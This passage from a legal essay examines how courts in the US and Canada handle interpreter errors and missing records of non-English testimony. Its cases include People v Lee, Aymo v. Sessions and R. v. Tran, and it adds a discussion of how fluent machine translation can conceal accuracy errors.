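In New York, Thomas Lee had reason to distrust an interpreter but knew of no mistake in the interpreting. Prosecutors charged him and a codefendant with stealing several thousand dollars' worth of property from a couple's Manhattan apartment. Before the wife testified in Cantonese, the interpreter told the judge that he was a friend of her husband, who had introduced the interpreter's father to construction loan officials. The interpreter also knew that the husband had "served federal time". The defence asked for a different interpreter. The judge let the defence lawyer question the interpreter, then kept him.

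In *People v Lee* (2013), Judge Pigott wrote for the four judges of New York's highest court who upheld the conviction. They thought the trial judge was in the best position to decide whether the interpreter was biased. The interpreter had disclosed the friendship himself, denied that he would be uncomfortable, and knew nothing about the facts of the case. He was a state employee under oath, so the judges presumed he knew his duty to translate word for word. They thought the risk of distortion was remote. The lower court had noted that another witness and surveillance video supported the conviction.

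Judge Rivera dissented, joined by Chief Judge Lippman. She objected that if an oath and ignorance of the case are enough to keep an interpreter, a defendant could never remove even one with an obvious conflict of interest. An experienced interpreter can work out which answers matter without reading the file, and even an honest one may unconsciously make a friend's testimony sound more reasonable.

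Rivera would have had the judge look for a replacement interpreter first. If the judge could not find one without disrupting the trial, he could have kept the same interpreter but would have had to preserve the original testimony. Lee could then have checked the interpretation, and an appeal court could have reviewed any errors he found. The trial judge relied instead on Lee's friends and relatives, assuming that if anything were wrong, they would have leapt into the well of the court, the area in front of the bench, to tell somebody.

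The majority's presumption is a reasonable prediction, because an interpreter who volunteers a conflict of interest is probably honest about his work too. But it gave Lee no way to check whether the prediction was right. Recording the Cantonese would have been a modest precaution that didn't require anyone to accuse the interpreter. *Cunningham* would not have helped Lee, because it requires the prosecution to show that a proven error was harmless, and Lee had not proven one.

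### When a transcript goes missing

American courts rarely grant a new trial just because part of the record is missing. In *People v Craig* (2022), Judge Riordan set out Michigan's approach after a court reporter lost her notes for the third day of Tommie Craig's trial for kidnapping and sexual offences. Nobody discovered the loss for almost a year. The court then held a hearing to reconstruct the day from memory. The prosecutor remembered roughly what the complainant had said, but the defence lawyer could not remember whether he had called any witnesses or made a closing argument.

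The judge at that hearing, Noah Hood, who later wrote the dissent in Kejjan's case, ordered a new trial. The appeal judges agreed for the narrower reason that Craig had identified specific errors that might have occurred that day. For example, the prosecution had crossed out "mentally incapable" in the written charges and put "mentally disabled", which has a different legal meaning, and nobody could establish whether the trial judge had repeated the wrong phrase to the jury. The missing transcript alone was not enough, because without a specific problem of this kind, Michigan courts generally presume that officials did their jobs properly.

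According to Riordan, most federal appeal courts that have considered the question also require a defendant to show specific prejudice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court then covering much of the South, had developed an exception, which Judge Tjoflat explained in *United States v. Selva* (1977). A court reporter fell ill during Henry Selva's trial and tried to tape the closing arguments, but the machine malfunctioned. Selva had a new lawyer for his appeal. Tjoflat held that when a substantial part of the record is missing, a new lawyer need not identify a specific error, because only a lawyer who was at the trial can fairly be expected to say what went wrong.

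This reasoning applies even more strongly to untranslated testimony, because a lawyer who doesn't know the language can't understand it even when present. Delling heard everything the complainant said but could not have told an appeal court what any of it meant.

Other courts have different rules for missing records. The Missouri Court of Appeals (2021) assumes prejudice when there is no trial transcript but requires proof of it when the transcript is only incomplete. In *Norvell v. Illinois* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court let a state refuse relief to a poor prisoner whose court reporter had died, because he had a lawyer at trial and had failed to pursue an appeal. The Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Ask an appellate attorney* (2025), written for Michigan defence lawyers, warns that a missing transcript more often obstructs an appeal than wins it.

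Cunningham's transcript contained the English side of the cross-examination, so it was not missing in the usual sense. A defendant who relied on the law of lost transcripts would first have to persuade a court that a record without the witness's own words is incomplete.

### Lost evidence and bad faith

The constitutional rule for lost physical evidence is harsher. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), Chief Justice Rehnquist held that failing to preserve "potentially useful evidence" violates due process only if the defendant can show that the police acted in bad faith. An Arizona jury had convicted Larry Youngblood of abducting and sexually assaulting a ten-year-old boy. The police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, and experts testified that timely tests on properly stored samples might have cleared Youngblood.

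He did not want judges to have to guess what lost evidence would have shown, or police to have to keep everything that might conceivably matter. He added that the police have no constitutional duty "to perform any particular tests". Justice Blackmun, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution requires a fair trial, not just a good-faith attempt at one. *Reimagining Youngblood's Bad Faith Requirement*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that newer DNA tests on the degraded evidence exonerated Youngblood in 2000. It also cites a survey by Teresa Chen, which found that defendants had proved bad faith in seven of the 1,675 published cases that had cited the decision by 2007.

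In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant's request for evidence does not remove the requirement to show that police destroyed it in bad faith. Police had followed their normal procedures when they destroyed a bag of white powder that had tested positive for cocaine. The defendant had requested the prosecution's physical evidence more than ten years earlier and had been a fugitive for most of the time since. Justice Stevens, who agreed only with the result, listed decisions from nine states whose courts had refused to make bad faith decisive under their own constitutions.

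A court can also respond to lost evidence without dismissing the case. The judge at Youngblood's trial told the jurors that if the State had lost or destroyed evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the State's interest. Federal appeals judge Noonan later held that a defendant must prove bad faith to have charges dismissed, but not to get a remedial jury instruction. Cunningham's trial judge might have given a similar instruction about the untranslated conversations, although the jurors would have had to guess what to infer from them.

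*Cunningham* does not seem to fit with these decisions. Wahls did not find that anyone had acted in bad faith by failing to make the tape. If a conviction can survive when police destroy evidence that the defendant requested, it seems odd that a state should lose one because nobody made a recording that he requested.

The two rules are compatible because the defendants complained about different things. Youngblood's constitutional claim was about the loss of the evidence. Cunningham had already proved a separate violation, the interpreter's interference with his cross-examination, and the tape mattered only because the prosecutor then had to show that the interference was harmless. The prosecutor could not do that by proving everyone's good faith. If Cunningham had complained only about the lack of a tape, he would very probably have lost under *Youngblood*. His case also fits the approach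 in *Craig*, since he could point to the exact exchanges that had gone wrong.

Wahls was more generous than Riordan in one respect, which was not sending Cunningham's case back for a hearing to reconstruct what was missing. In Craig's case, the court tried to reconstruct the missing day before anyone ordered a new trial. A similar hearing for Cunningham would probably have achieved little, because the people best placed to describe the untranslated conversations were the interpreter, who would have been defending her own work, and the complainant, whose credibility was the main issue in the trial.

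## Aymo v. Sessions, where the court had only the English transcript

Riad Aymo, an ethnic Oromo from Ethiopia, asked for asylum in the United States and told his story through an interpreter to an immigration judge, who did not believe him. In *Riad Abdulkadir Aymo v. Jefferson B. Sessions III* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new hearing because the interpretation had been incompetent. The three judges quote no Oromo and mention no recording of the hearing. They inferred the mistakes from the English transcript alone, whereas Ponce had a tape of his interpreter's Spanish.

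The decision is unpublished, so later judges do not have to follow it as precedent. Its tests come from published cases, mainly an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Perez-Lastor v. INS*.

### Why credibility matters so much

In an asylum case, an immigration judge questions the applicant and decides without a jury. The applicant can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court. People who flee a prison camp rarely bring documents proving they were held there, so the outcome often depends on whether the judge believes them.

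The judge has a lot of freedom to disbelieve the applicant. A US Department of Justice brief in Martinez v. Holder sets out the rules. Under a 2005 law, an inconsistency can count against an applicant even if it is unrelated to the heart of the claim. A federal court can reverse the decision only if the evidence would compel a reasonable person to reach the opposite one. So if an interpreter gets a number wrong and the judge thinks the applicant made the mistake, the applicant can lose the case.

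Everett (2023) explains in *The Language of Record*, a Connecticut Law Review note, that immigration court interpreters translate only what the applicant says and what people say directly to him. If the lawyers and the judge discuss a contradiction in his testimony among themselves, he may never learn what it is. An audio recording of the hearing may exist, but the transcript gives his answers only in the interpreter's English.

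### Guards who "escaped"

The Ninth Circuit judges restated three kinds of evidence that tend to show incompetent interpretation: mistranslated words, answers that do not fit the questions, and remarks by the witness that he is having trouble understanding. They found plenty of each in Aymo's transcript.

Their best example is the word "escape". When Aymo reached the border, an officer interviewed him through a different interpreter and recorded in a sworn statement that he had "escaped" from detention in Ethiopia. At the hearing, Aymo testified that his captors had "released" him. The Board treated this as a change of story, but Aymo insisted, "I never said that I escaped."

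At the hearing, Aymo was also asked how often the guards had beaten him. In the interpreter's English, he replied that the guards "were escaping", then coming back after two or three days to question and beat him. Guards would have no reason to escape from their own camp, and the judges thought Aymo had more likely said that they were leaving or going, and that both interpreters had mistranslated the word.

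This is convincing because if one interpreter could mistakenly use "escape" for guards going off duty, another could have made the same mistake about a prisoner who walked out after the guards let him go. The argument holds even though the judges do not identify the Oromo word.

Aymo described two arrests of his father, one in 1991 and another in 2000, and the interpreter said of them, "He was arrested for two times, for the second time." The immigration judge, Lorraine Munoz, later asked where his father was. Aymo answered that he was in jail because the authorities had arrested him again after Aymo left the country. Munoz told Aymo that he had changed his testimony from two arrests to three, and the Board agreed that he had been inconsistent.

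The appeal judges blamed the interpreter for saying "two times" before correcting it to "for the second time". They were right that Aymo had not contradicted himself, but the transcript does not show who made the correction. Aymo may have corrected himself in Oromo, and a careful interpreter would then have translated both versions. Even the uncorrected English fits the rest of his story, since two arrests by 2000 and one after he left make three.

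District Judge Vince Chhabria, who joined the decision and also wrote separately, called this testimony unclear rather than inconsistent. He thought Munoz seemed interested only in establishing a contradiction, and that Aymo had also been denied a neutral judge. The Ninth Circuit found similar problems in the case of a man named Chen, in a ruling available on FindLaw. Chen spoke Fuqing but had a Mandarin interpreter, and the judges found errors "apparent from the transcript" that the immigration judge's open hostility had made worse.

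The inference about the beatings is the weakest. Aymo first testified that his last beating was two to three weeks before his release. Asked whether the guards had beaten him at all in that time, he said that in "the last moments" the punishment was less harsh and they were "just kicking me here and there". When the government's lawyer pressed him about the final two weeks, Aymo said that the guards had beaten him slightly, then that he had not understood the question, and then, "Two weeks. Two weeks." The Board concluded that he had given two different times for the last beating.

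The appeal judges took "the last moments" to mean the last months of his detention, when the beatings became less frequent, and decided that the interpreter had probably failed to convey the timing. That is plausible, but so are other readings. For example, Aymo may not have counted a few kicks as a beating until the lawyer asked about slight ones, in which case the interpreter may have made no mistake. A recording of what was said in Oromo could probably have settled which reading was right.

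Answers that do not fit the question have the same weakness as evidence, because a witness who is dodging the question also gives them. The judges relied on an exchange about Aymo's passport. According to the border statement, Colombian police had taken it, but he testified that he had lost it while running from armed thieves. He explained that the officer had confused him with a Kenyan man interviewed just before him. Munoz asked whether he had been in touch with the Kenyan man before that man's interview. Aymo said that they had spoken before his own interview. When she repeated the question, he answered, "Yes, we were talking easily."

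He had nothing obvious to gain by dodging that question, so a bad translation is the better explanation. He also said at least three times that he had not understood. The government replied that he had answered yes when asked whether he could understand the interpreter. The judges gave this answer little weight, for the same reason as the Indiana justices in Diaz's case.

### An interview that nobody recorded

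The border statement had other problems. According to the statement, when the officer asked Aymo whether he knew his father's birthday, he answered, "I don't know her birthday." When asked whether he was mentally capable of understanding the questions, he supposedly answered no, and the officer continued the interview. The statement also said that the police wanted to kill him because they thought he had a "master plan" to turn young people against the government. At the hearing, he explained that the master plan was the government's plan to develop the capital, Addis Ababa, and that it had led young Oromo to protest. Reports and declarations in the file supported his explanation.

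The judges repeated a rule from earlier Ninth Circuit cases that immigration authorities should not fault an applicant for differences between an informal interview and later testimony if nobody transcribed or recorded the interview. Without a record, nobody can tell whether the officer, the interpreter or the applicant caused the difference.

This rule only stops the government from using an interview to discredit the applicant when it has kept no way to check what he said. Officers still don't have to record anything, and the applicant's version may still be false. The rule is fairly easy for the government to follow, since an officer who wants to rely on an interview can record it.

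### Would a better translation have made a difference?

Aymo also had to show prejudice. The judges restate the test as whether "a better translation would have made a difference" to the outcome of the hearing, and call it "onerous, but not insurmountable". In Ramirez-Matias's case, available on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a better translation "likely" would have made a difference. The word "likely" matters because someone without the original speech can hardly be sure what a better translation would have been.

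The judges traced most of the Board's reasons for disbelieving Aymo to the interpreting: the release, the passport, the arrests, the beatings and the answers that seemed evasive. This is easier than working out how one wrong word affected a jury, because the Board explains its decisions in writing and jurors usually do not. If the Board had written only that Aymo was not credible, it would have been much harder for him to show how the interpreter's mistakes had hurt his case.

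The Board had also called his testimony vague and implausible, which no single mistranslation could explain. One complaint was that he could not say how he had obtained an identity card without a birth certificate, but the transcript contains an explanation in poor English. Officials in his kebele, the local district, counted and registered residents, and the kebele office issued the card from its files. Munoz replied, "Okay, if that's what you think is the way it's done."

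For the rest, the judges wrote that there was "no telling" what other details Aymo could have given with a competent interpreter. In *Cunningham*, the prosecutor carried the burden of proof and lost because of the same kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty helped Aymo even though he carried the burden himself. The judges seem to have given him the benefit of the doubt because he had already shown that so much else was wrong.

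The judges were also lenient about how Aymo had raised the issue. Courts normally require an applicant to put a complaint to the Board first. Aymo had no lawyer at that stage, and his brief, in a language he barely spoke, never mentioned due process. But it did say that he had answered over 400 questions honestly and that the transcripts would prove it, and the judges held that this was enough to alert the Board.

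A patient judge can prevent the harm. In *Barrientos v. United States Immigration & Naturalization Service*, the interpreter mistranslated words and got lost, but the immigration judge clarified what the witness meant each time. The appeal judges found no prejudice. This works only if the judge notices that something is unclear.

A court can also correct an interpreter's mistakes without finding that the hearing was unfair. In another unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit (2017) held that the evidence did not support a finding that an applicant named Singh was not credible, because the inconsistencies came from apparent translation errors rather than dishonesty. The judges in Aymo's case did not need to decide whether the evidence supported the finding against him.

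The court sent the case back for a new hearing with a new interpreter and suggested a different judge. It also told the immigration authorities not to use Aymo's earlier testimony, because it seriously doubted that the English translation was accurate. A second interpreter might have salvaged some of that testimony from a good recording, but without one Aymo had to describe his detention and beatings again, and any difference from his first account could raise the same doubts about him.

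### Kuqo v. Ashcroft, where nobody used the tape

Judge Sykes (2004) dealt with the opposite situation in *Kuqo v. Ashcroft*, a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Illinois and two neighbouring states. Arben Kuqo, an Albanian, said that leaders of a private political association had threatened and attacked him after he complained about corruption and cigarette smuggling. He spoke the Tosk dialect of Albanian, but his interpreter spoke Gheg. They had a practice conversation before the hearing, and Kuqo confirmed to the hearing judge that he was happy to go ahead.

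During the hearing, an unidentified man at the back of the room started gesturing. Kuqo's lawyer took this to mean that the translation was wrong and asked whether the man could help find the mistake. The judge refused to act on a stranger's gestures but promised to watch for signs of miscommunication. Almost seven months later, Kuqo finished his testimony through an interpreter who spoke his dialect. He lost, and on appeal he argued that the first interpreter had denied him a fair hearing.

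Kuqo's lawyer admitted to the appeal judges that the hearing was on tape and that a second translator could have checked it, but nobody had arranged that or sworn an affidavit identifying the interpreter's errors. Sykes held that Kuqo had shown neither a flawed translation nor any prejudice. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in a ruling published on Justia, where the petitioners alleged two errors but did not explain why the translations were wrong or what the correct testimony would have been.

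The result is hard to object to, because Kuqo had the evidence that Cunningham lacked and did not use it. Even a list of errors might not have saved his claim. The immigration judge had rejected it mainly because he feared a private group that was trying to silence him, and because he had voluntarily returned to Albania in 1997. Neither reason seems to depend on the exact wording of his testimony.

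But one of Sykes's observations, that Kuqo had testified in some detail and seemed fully capable of making his case, is weaker than it looks. Either a good interpreter or one who half understood Tosk and filled the gaps with sensible guesses would produce a transcript like that. The tape would have shown which kind Kuqo had. On appeal, an applicant with no second translation may be better off with a terrible interpreter than a mediocre one, because a terrible interpreter leaves odd sentences in the transcript.

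### Errors that read smoothly

An English transcript alone can reveal an interpreter's mistake if the English is strange, but not if it reads normally. "He escaped from detention" reads normally, and so does a claim that the police suspected somebody of having a master plan. Aymo's judges caught the first mistake partly because another interpreter later said that the guards escaped too. Other evidence about the government's plan helped them catch the second. If the judges hadn't happened to have this evidence, both mistakes would have looked like Aymo's own words.

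All three kinds of evidence would be weak for the man with the coat. "I was pretending to pay" contains no strange word and answers the prosecutor's question, and he had no reason to say that he didn't understand. In a real immigration case on FindLaw, an interpreter made this type of error by translating "mestizo", meaning a person of mixed race, as "indigenous". Either word fits easily into a question about someone's ethnicity. The Board called the error harmless.

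Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can largely judge fluency from a translation alone, but can judge accuracy only by comparing the translation with the source. A fluent translation may leave something out, change a name or reverse who did what to whom, and reading it more carefully does not solve this.

AI translation makes the problem worse because current systems usually write well even when they are wrong. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), a paper from the translation company Language Weaver, describes how the errors have changed. Older systems sometimes repeated a word dozens of times, which anyone could spot. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, sometimes add a few plausible words instead. In one example, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile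 program" became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's programme. The source named no country, though the guess may well have been right. If an asylum applicant said "they arrested him" and the system guessed who "they" were, that guess could decide the claim.

They also tested whether software could find such additions in 197 English-to-Italian translations that language models made in 2023. Professional translators' notes identified 22 additions. A tool that looks for words with no counterpart in the source found 17 of them but also raised 59 false alarms. The five it missed were single words. Automatic checking is even harder because some additions are good translation, as when "Al's was around the corner" became a sentence about Al's shop.

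A high score from an evaluation program is also poor evidence that a translation matches what a particular person said, because the score can barely change when the original sentence does. Gain and colleagues kept good translations but swapped the source sentences for unrelated ones. For German to English, the average score from COMET, a widely used program, fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. It fell to 0.43 when they swapped the human translation that COMET also uses for comparison.

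People do not reliably catch these errors. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors saw her Spanish messages with English translations, rated each translation and chose which of two photographs showed the place she meant. Some translations were clumsy but harmless, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others read better but pointed to the wrong place. In one message, she described stepping on letters from many languages, but the English translation used "write", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

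Visitors with good Spanish noticed both the clumsy translations and the ones with the wrong meaning. Those with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy ones, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. Translations with the wrong meaning led the last two groups to choose the wrong photograph more often, but the type of error did not significantly affect how confident people felt.

A museum game has low stakes, and the researchers chose and partly engineered the errors. Judges looking for mistakes in a transcript would presumably catch more of the clumsy ones, as Aymo's judges did. But they would be no better at catching the others, and they would have less information than the visitors, who could see the Spanish.

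The gap between fluency and accuracy in AI translation is probably widest for languages with little written material for the systems to learn from. Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025), in *ELR-1000*, had six language models translate recipes from ten languages of eastern India into English. The translations nearly always scored higher for fluency than for accuracy. One model turned star fruit into bamboo shoots, and for the hardest languages the models invented entirely different recipes. Giving the models background about the language and some sample translations helped a lot. The researchers tested only three recipes per language and mostly used other AI systems to score the translations, so the exact scores matter less than the invented recipes.

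*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems in May and June 2026 on 36 languages, including Aymo's language, Oromo. It used sentences about the pandemic and set a minimum score for a usable translation. No system reached that score when translating from English into Oromo, and Microsoft's did not offer Oromo. For nearly all the languages, translations into English scored higher than translations from English.

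That imbalance would be a problem in an asylum interview, where officials already use AI tools, or on an emergency text line like the one Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe visiting in *LLMs in the Real World*, where no human translator checks the messages during or after the exchange. An Oromo speaker would be answering badly translated questions, but his answers would appear in tidy English. The only sign of the bad translation in the transcript might be answers that missed the point, and Munoz took Aymo's for evasion.

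## R. v. Tran, where no proof of harm was needed

Unlike Riad Aymo, Quoc Dung Tran did not have to show that a better translation would have made a difference to his case. A Nova Scotia court had convicted Tran, a Vietnamese man, of sexual assault. In *R. v. Tran (Q.D.)* (1994), Chief Justice Lamer held for all seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada that denying an accused person proper interpretation is itself the harm.

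The case against Tran depended on identification. A few hours after the alleged assault, the complainant told police that two Asian men had attacked her, one of them fat and clean-shaven. She later picked Tran's photograph from a line-up. At trial he was slender and had a moustache, but she identified him as the fat, clean-shaven man. The defence wanted evidence of his weight at the time, so it called his court-appointed interpreter as a witness.

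The trial judge and the defence lawyer told the interpreter to translate his own testimony in full as he gave it, but he answered in English. According to a case summary used as a practice exercise in the Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General's *Bilingual Court Interpretation Test Preparation Module*, he gave Tran only one sentence in Vietnamese after the defence's questions and another after the prosecution's. The first sentence mentioned something that nobody had said. He then had an exchange with the judge that apparently nobody translated.

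This testimony was brief and had limited value as evidence. The court heard all of it in English, and only Tran missed it. He did not object at trial, so an American court would probably have applied plain error review, and it is hard to see how he could have shown that a fuller translation would have changed the verdict. Nova Scotia's appeal court upheld the conviction. The docket of *Quoc Dung Tran v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1994) shows that the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial in February, on the day it heard his appeal. Lamer's reasons followed in September.

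### Five criteria for adequate interpretation

Section 14 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution, gives any party or witness who does not understand or speak the language of the proceedings "the right to the assistance of an interpreter". The section doesn't specify how good the interpreter must be, so Lamer set out five criteria.

The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 14*, a guide to the provision, explains them. Three kinds of failure occurred at Tran's trial. An earlier case, *Ming v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration)* (1990), involved a failure of competency. The Federal Court of Appeal held that a Chinese refugee claimant who could not understand his interpreter had not received a fair hearing.

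| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Interpretation throughout, without gaps | Nobody translated the interpreter's exchange with the judge for Tran |
| Precision | As close as possible to word for word and idea for idea, in the first person, with no comments or tidying up | Two sentences replaced two rounds of questions and answers, and one of them was wrong |
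| Impartiality | An interpreter with no connection to the parties and no interest in the outcome | A friend or relative of a party interprets |
| Competency | A sworn interpreter whose work is good enough for justice to be done and seen to be done | The interpreter in *Ming* spoke too quickly, in a different dialect, and mixed in English words |
| Contemporaneousness | Interpretation while people are speaking or, preferably, straight after they speak | Tran heard each summary only after the questioning had finished |

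The judges had no reason to think that Tran's interpreter was biased, but they warned courts not to let one person both interpret and testify unless the case was exceptional. Lamer did not demand perfection, because he regarded interpreting as "an inherently human endeavour" that people often do in poor conditions. He also expected less precision from a court interpreter than from a translator of written text, who has more time.

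### Lapses that count

An accused person must also show that the lapse happened while the case was being advanced. If Tran's interpreter had fallen silent while the judge and lawyers agreed on a recess or a date for the next hearing, Tran would have had no claim. Under Lamer's test, a case is being advanced when there is a development on a point of procedure, evidence or law that affects the parties' "vital interests". Witness testimony easily meets this test.

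This requirement lets courts dismiss many trivial complaints without guessing what influenced the verdict. A judge can usually tell from the transcript whether a witness was testifying or the lawyers were discussing scheduling. The Action Committee's *Interpretation in the Courts*, guidance from a body that helps Canadian courts modernise, makes a similar distinction for automated translation. The committee thinks it may suit some routine administrative appearances but not substantive matters.

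In practice, judges applying the test can come close to asking about harm. To explain why the lapses in Tran's trial were not trivial, the judges pointed out that the testimony concerned identification, on which his whole defence rested. An American judge deciding whether an error was harmless would probably start with the same fact, but would then ask how much this brief testimony could have mattered. Lamer thought it wrong to ask that when deciding whether there had been a violation.

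### Why harm affects only the remedy

Lamer's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Section 14 guarantees an interpreter without qualification, and nothing in it requires a court to assess afterwards whether the accused's defence suffered.
2. The section also protects witnesses and people in civil cases. If its only purpose were to protect the defence in a criminal trial, there would be no reason to give them the same right.
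3. Being denied proper interpretation while the case is being advanced is therefore prejudicial in itself and violates the section.
4. Any actual harm matters when the court chooses a remedy under section 24(1) of the Charter, which allows whatever is "appropriate and just".

The point about witnesses is the most convincing. Most witnesses have nothing to win or lose from the verdict, so the right must protect something other than a stake in the verdict. Lamer identified this as understanding and being understood.

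These steps alone did not entitle Tran to a new trial. Under *Chapman*, an American court can find a constitutional violation and still uphold the conviction, and Canada's Criminal Code has its own provisions for harmless errors. Tran won because Lamer held that those provisions do not apply to violations of section 14. He reasoned that denying a constitutional right is by its nature a serious error of law, so a court cannot call it minor or harmless.

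That reasoning is weaker, because an official can violate an important right without making a difference to anyone. A better reason is that nobody can reconstruct what an accused person would have done with information he never received. If Tran had understood the testimony about his weight, he might have told his lawyer that the interpreter was thinking of the wrong year, and the lawyer could have asked another question. A recording can prove that the translation left something out, but not what the lawyer would have asked otherwise. Under Lamer's rule, an accused person has to prove only the omission.

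The usual remedy is to rehear the issue or proceeding in which the violation occurred, and the accused doesn't normally need to prove harm to get it. Courts that notice the violation in time have other options, such as adjourning until an interpreter is available. An accused person who proves additional harm, such as the expense of a second trial, may also get damages.

### Cost, finality and tactical silence

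A second trial is a drastic remedy for a few minutes of weak testimony. The complainant may have to describe the assault again, and memories will have faded in the meantime. Lamer responded by limiting what counts as a violation. Interpretation need not be perfect, administrative matters do not count, and the purpose of the right is "a level and fair playing field", not an advantage over people who speak the court's language. These limits should reduce the number of new trials, but they do not help the complainant when a court does order one. The best defence of the remedy is that the state can usually avoid a second trial by hiring a good interpreter and stopping the first trial when something goes wrong.

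Lamer also had to address the worry about tactical silence. His judgment cites *United States v. Joshi*, the 1990 American decision. The Alaska Court System quotes *Joshi* for the same warning that the judges repeated in *Ramirez*.

Lamer made the judge and the lawyers share responsibility. A judge must watch for signs that someone needs an interpreter, even if nobody asks for one, and lawyers on both sides must speak up if they become aware of the need. An accused person can give up the right to an interpreter only clearly, personally and with full knowledge of what he is losing, and sometimes he cannot give it up at all. But Lamer allowed courts to weigh silence at trial against someone who showed no sign of difficulty and first mentioned interpretation on appeal.

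This does not fully answer the worry. Tran's lawyer had told the interpreter to translate everything and could hear that the interpreter was not doing so. Nothing suggests that the lawyer kept quiet on purpose, but a lawyer who did would have won the client a new trial.

### Mohammadian and the first opportunity to complain

Judges in refugee cases later dealt with this problem by requiring an early complaint. Lamer had left open whether his rules applied outside criminal trials, and the question came up when Soliman Mohammadian, an Iranian Kurd, claimed refugee status in Canada in 1997. His first hearing was adjourned because he and the interpreter, a Turkish Kurd, could communicate only in English. The second hearing, with an Iranian Kurd interpreting, went well. Mohammadian later swore that he had struggled to understand the third interpreter, an Iraqi Kurd, and had chosen his words carefully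 so that the interpreter could follow. Mohammadian's witness said he had understood about half of what the interpreter said.

Neither man objected at the hearing, and neither did Mohammadian's lawyer. Mohammadian first complained after he lost, when he filed his papers for a court challenge. Unlike Arben Kuqo, he had his tape checked. Another Iranian Kurd, Chris Yousefi, listened to it and found mistakes in both directions.

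In *Mohammadian v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000), Judge Pelletier of the Federal Court held that the five criteria applied to refugee hearings and that Mohammadian did not have to prove harm. Requiring proof, he wrote, would imply that officials may violate a constitutional right as long as nobody suffers. But he also held that claimants must complain at the first opportunity when they can reasonably be expected to, instead of holding back known defects "as insurance against future disappointments". Mohammadian said he thought he was not allowed to complain. Pelletier did not believe him, because Mohammadian had already seen one hearing adjourned over the interpreter.

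Three Federal Court of Appeal judges agreed in *Mohammadian v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2001). Judge Stone noted that about 31,000 new refugee claims had arrived in 1999–2000 and thought that late complaints would slow the work. He also described Yousefi's examples as relatively minor. Mohammadian had a recording and a second person's account of the errors, and he did not have to prove harm, but he lost because he had complained too late.

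Stone wrote that a claimant is "always in the best position to know whether the interpretation is accurate". Diaz's case showed that this is true of only half the interpretation. Pelletier had been more careful, accepting that it may be unreasonable to expect a claimant to complain earlier about errors in a language they don't understand. The Federal Court took the same view in *Mah* (2013). According to the Department of Justice Canada, the judge held that claimants do not waive errors they did not know about, and that whoever alleges a waiver must prove that the claimant knew.

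Courts have also applied section 14 to labour arbitration and a dispute over spousal support. Several have refused to extend it to police investigations and arrests, although questioning someone without an interpreter can violate other Charter rights.

### When the record is silent

In 2003 an Ontario jury convicted Janusz Rybak of second-degree murder after a seven-week trial. His Polish interpreter, Diana Zywulco, was not accredited, and Rybak argued on appeal that he had not received the full interpretation he was entitled to. According to Bailey's *No Bright Line Rule in Interpretation Cases* (2008), he claimed that Lamer's criteria were breached even if an interpreter missed only a few unimportant words.

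Justice Watt rejected the appeal. York University's *Protecting the Right to Interpreter Assistance* (2009), a critical commentary on the case, quotes him calling the trial record "eerily silent", with no suggestion of incompetence. He pointed out that competence and accreditation are different. Rybak himself had asked for Zywulco, and an accredited colleague considered her one of the best Polish interpreters at the court. The Supreme Court of Canada (2009) declined to hear a further appeal.

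The commentary objects that the ruling makes accreditation look optional. At the time, candidates in Ontario needed only what one interpreter called a "tourist level" of each language, a one-day workshop and seven correct answers out of ten. Accreditation that easy would not have proved much about Zywulco either way. The absence of any recorded sign of trouble is better evidence, because a man who could not follow a seven-week trial would probably have shown it. But the record would look the same if an interpreter had left things out without anyone noticing.

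Recent appellants have not done much better. A Quebec jury convicted Altamond Little of manslaughter and second-degree murder. He did not complain about the interpretation until his appeal, and in 2022 the appeal judges found that the interpretation, though not always perfect, met all five criteria. The Supreme Court of Canada refused him extra time to apply for a further appeal, so it did not rule on his argument (docket, *Altamond Jr. Little v. His Majesty the King*, 2025).

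Complaints made during a trial are easier to check. Law Times' *Interpreter fully captured meaning of words conveyed to and by accused* summarises a case in which a juror, who in Massachusetts would have had to disregard the original Punjabi, sent the judge a note about an interpreter's poor translation. The judge ordered another interpreter to audit the testimony, then refused a mistrial because many of the flaws were immaterial. Canadian Lawyer's *New ruling shows continuing gap in court interpretation services* reports that Justice Conlan, in Ontario, declared a mistrial after holding a hearing on an accredited interpreter's work.

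A judge who dismisses errors as immaterial could end up considering harm after all, which the Department of Justice guide warns against. The judge can avoid this by asking whether the error changed the meaning of what someone said, rather than whether it changed the verdict.

Canadian appeal courts also presume that an interpreter was accurate until the claimant shows otherwise. Proving an error can be impossible if nobody recorded the interpreter. A witness told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that interpreters used to whisper to the accused, so "nobody knew if the quality of the interpretation was any good", but that they now had to speak aloud and on the record. In British Columbia, court officials who receive a serious complaint about accuracy hire an independent interpreter to review the audio.

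The man with the coat would have a strong claim in Canada if he had a tape of himself saying "Pretendía pagar". The interpreter reversed the meaning of his central answer while he was testifying, and he could not have known that the English was wrong. He would not have to argue about whether he would have been convicted anyway because of the film of him cutting off the security tag. Without the tape, the court would presume that he had said he was pretending.

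## Commonwealth v. AdonSoto, where a court told police to record

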